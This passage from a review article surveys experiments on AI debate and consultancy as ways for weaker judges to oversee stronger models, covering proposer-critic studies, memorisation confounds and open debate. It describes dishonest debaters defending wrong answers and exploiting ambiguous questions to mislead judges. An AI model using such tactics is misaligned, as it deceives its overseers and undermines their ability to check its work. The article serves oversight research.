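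Kenton and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation for the weak results. Developers train and select models to answer questions directly, so the models may be unfamiliar with judging an argument between two experts, and some training in judging might help. Asking the judges to reason before giving a verdict made them less accurate or had no clear effect, perhaps because weak judges preferred their own reasoning to the experts' better arguments.

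Better debaters raised the judge's accuracy a little, most clearly when there was a hidden text. On closed tasks, the judge depended less on what the debaters told it. Yet hiding a text doesn't fully explain when ability matters. Engels and colleagues found that performance changed with the models' general ability in similar ways on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, but hardly at all on BoolQ. Models already know a lot of Wikipedia, where BoolQ's passages come from, so hiding an article may not create much of an information gap.

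### A critic whose claims the judge can check

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, gives a more encouraging answer with newer models. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and argued for its view. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the version without a critic, the proposer defended its own solution. Neither format forced a model to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

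The problems came from programming competitions and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The judge could see everything except the official solution.

The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1* because plain accuracy can reward a judge that accepts everything. F1 combines precision P, the share of answers the judge labels "correct" that really are correct, with recall R, the share of correct answers that it labels "correct":

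F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

They calculated F1 once for correct answers and once for incorrect ones, then averaged the two to get macro-F1. If 70% of the answers are correct and the judge accepts every answer, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

The "checked" columns in the table show the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked through the claims itself instead of summarising the participants' arguments.

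| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone (proposer / judge) | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points | Checked, without critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
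| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs, where the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had little to add. The judges in those two pairs also checked far less once a critic had spoken.

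In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at assessing solutions than at producing them, yet two of the judges gained nothing. Checking can therefore be easier than solving without the judge benefiting. In the successful code pair, adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic worked less well than debate, so the benefit there didn't come only from running more models.

Gemini 3 Flash is the most interesting case for the objection. It could solve only one puzzle in eight, while the model it was judging could solve five in eight, but the critic still helped it. A critic might say that the proposed rule gives the wrong colour in one corner of an example grid, and a judge that can't find the correct rule may still be able to look at that corner. If the solution is a program, the critic can describe an input that makes it fail. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong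 solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points.

Showing a judge the right line can therefore help with an ability gap, if the judge can check it. In the proof example, someone who could never have found the error may still understand "a and b are equal, so you are dividing by zero". The hard cases are those where the judge can't follow even the smallest useful step.

The evidence for these two conditions is thin, as the researchers acknowledge. In all five pairs, either both conditions held or both failed, so we can't tell whether one matters more. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pair fell by roughly half, to 7.3 points, but remained statistically significant. Code and puzzles are also unusually easy to check in small pieces. The researchers hope critics could also expose a hidden assumption in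 a research proposal, but didn't test this.

### Little-known facts with nothing to quote

In their October 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues used topics that few people know much about instead of hiding text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements about each. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The researchers collected 507 human judgements across five experiments, and each participant in the main debate experiment judged one debate.

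About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Before the debate, 41.3% chose the correct statement, and afterwards 57.6% did (p = 0.028). Consultancy didn't help, with 51.3% correct before and 48.8% after.

The improvement after debate is evidence that arguments can correct people's beliefs without verified quotes. But the percentages correspond to 38 and 53 people out of 92, and 92 people guessing would quite often produce at least 53 correct answers. The debate group also started about ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Confident judges were much less reliable than in story debates. When participants in the debate and group-discussion experiments rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, they were right 74% of the time, whereas Khan and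 colleagues' judges were right 94% of the time at a similar threshold.

The participants mainly lacked facts, not the skill to follow a long chain of reasoning, so this is not a pure test of an ability gap. Carro and colleagues say that their task is hard because of its subject matter. The important difference from a hidden story may be that the debaters had no common text to quote, so the judge had to decide which unfamiliar claims to believe.

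The model judges already knew most of the answers.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

All of these changes could be due to chance, except GPT-5.2's gain and the small Gemma model's large loss. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change their minds. They also suspect that it works best when the debater is somewhat stronger than the judge, but not so much stronger that the judge can't follow. They didn't vary the gap in strength systematically, so this second idea remains a guess.

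Some models were also instructed to start from a false view of the topic, to imitate people with mistaken beliefs. Under these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the correct statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models were told both to answer from the assigned view and to revise it if they heard good reasons, which may have confused them. Still, tests with fiction leave out the difficulty of mistaken beliefs.

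### Has the judge already read the story?

If a model remembers a story from its training, hiding the text doesn't create an information gap. Researchers usually check for this with the naive baseline, and GPT-4 Turbo scored no better than chance on it.

The check could miss cases where the judge remembers the story only after reading a quotation from it. The consultancy results help to rule this out, because consultants quote from the story too. GPT-4 Turbo reached only 54% in consultancy, so the quotations can't have helped it recall much.

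Published evidence on newer models is sparse. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% of QuALITY questions correctly when given the four options but not the texts. Guessing would give 25%. The difference needn't come from memory, because general knowledge can help with the magazine articles in QuALITY and some wrong options are easy to eliminate. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models also beat chance on questions about invented documents before they had trained on those documents, and a look at the questions showed that one or two options were often implausible.

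Training the Llama model on a large collection of synthetic text based on the QuALITY documents raised its score without access to the documents to 56.2%. Exposure to the material can therefore raise the naive baseline substantially, so a test whose baseline was at chance in 2024 might have a much higher one now. No comparable score seems to be public for the leading models of 2026.

A judge that partly remembers a story might also be misled by errors in its memory during a debate. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, treated QuALITY as absent from the original training of six open models, then trained the models on it. When these models reasoned about the questions from memory, 44% to 55% of their sentences contained a claim that conflicted with the source.

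Experimenters can choose less familiar texts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses Project Gutenberg books for a writing task. It gives priority to an author's less-downloaded titles and drops passages that a direct test flags as memorised. A new debate test could do the same, or use newly written stories.

### Two answers, one of them correct

The judge in these tests knows that one of the two answers is right, so refuting one proves the other. The manager has no such guarantee. If one model claims that no supplier can raise prices without notice and another claims that two can, both may be wrong, since the true number could be three.

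A test can avoid this by asking the judge to accept or reject one answer, as in the proposer-critic study. The model writes its own solution, the critic may agree with it, and nobody has to supply a plausible alternative. But when an answer is rejected, the manager learns only that it is wrong, and she still has to find the right one.

The choice of wrong option also affects how hard the test is. Khan and colleagues used the best distractor, while Kenton and colleagues usually picked a wrong answer at random when they reduced multiple-choice questions to two options. A random option may be easier to reject, so accuracy figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable, even when the questions come from the same kind of source.

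Real questions may also have no clear answer, and without the strict selection used in the story experiments, a dishonest debater can exploit this. In 6 of 12 TruthfulQA debates that the judge got wrong, Kenton and colleagues found that the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had interpreted it to suit the assigned answer. A debater could do the same with the manager's question by arguing about whether a fuel surcharge counts as a price rise.

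The test would be more realistic if it included such questions and allowed "unclear" as a verdict. The experimenters would then need readers who agree on which questions are unclear, but in some documents even that is ambiguous.

The stories are short and fictional, but Kenton and colleagues' extractive tasks suggest that debate can also help with factual texts. However, their hidden text for GPQA was an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which gives the honest debater far better material than the dishonest one. Wikipedia articles are a fairer test, but most are too short to address the difficulties with documents of hundreds of pages.

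### Experts who choose their own answer

Consultants in the main experiments defend the wrong answer half the time, which is harsher than normal use. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes consultancy as able to induce automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. Such trust is especially harmful when the consultant is wrong half the time.

The one-expert format is realistic. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But the way the expert gets its answer needs to change.

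Kenton and colleagues therefore also analysed *open consultancy*, in which the expert defends the answer it would choose. They reused the existing consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when it answered directly. They did the same for *open debate*, in which one debater defends the model's own choice and the other opposes it. The model's choice was correct on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of questions with images.

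In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the expert when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected far more of the wrong choices but also some of the right ones. On the extractive tasks, this made open debate less accurate overall than open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did worse with open debate.

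An invented example shows why overall accuracy can be the wrong measure here. Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. In open consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of the model's right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. In open debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 79.8 | 67.2 |
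| Wrong answers accepted | 15.2 | 8.0 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80.6% | 75.2% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 84.0% | 89.4% |

Someone who only wants as many correct verdicts as possible would prefer consultancy, but a developer who uses the verdicts for training might prefer debate, because consultancy rewards the model's mistakes as readily as its correct answers.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* runs the expert once on each side of a question and measures how much better it scores when it argues for the truth, so there is no need to choose a particular share of wrong answers. A large difference means that the expert does better by being honest, however often it would have been wrong. The experiment uses school mathematics, with stronger models as experts, some with a calculator, and a weaker model as the judge. The same calculation would work for stories hidden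 from the judge, because Khan and colleagues already ran their consultants on both sides.
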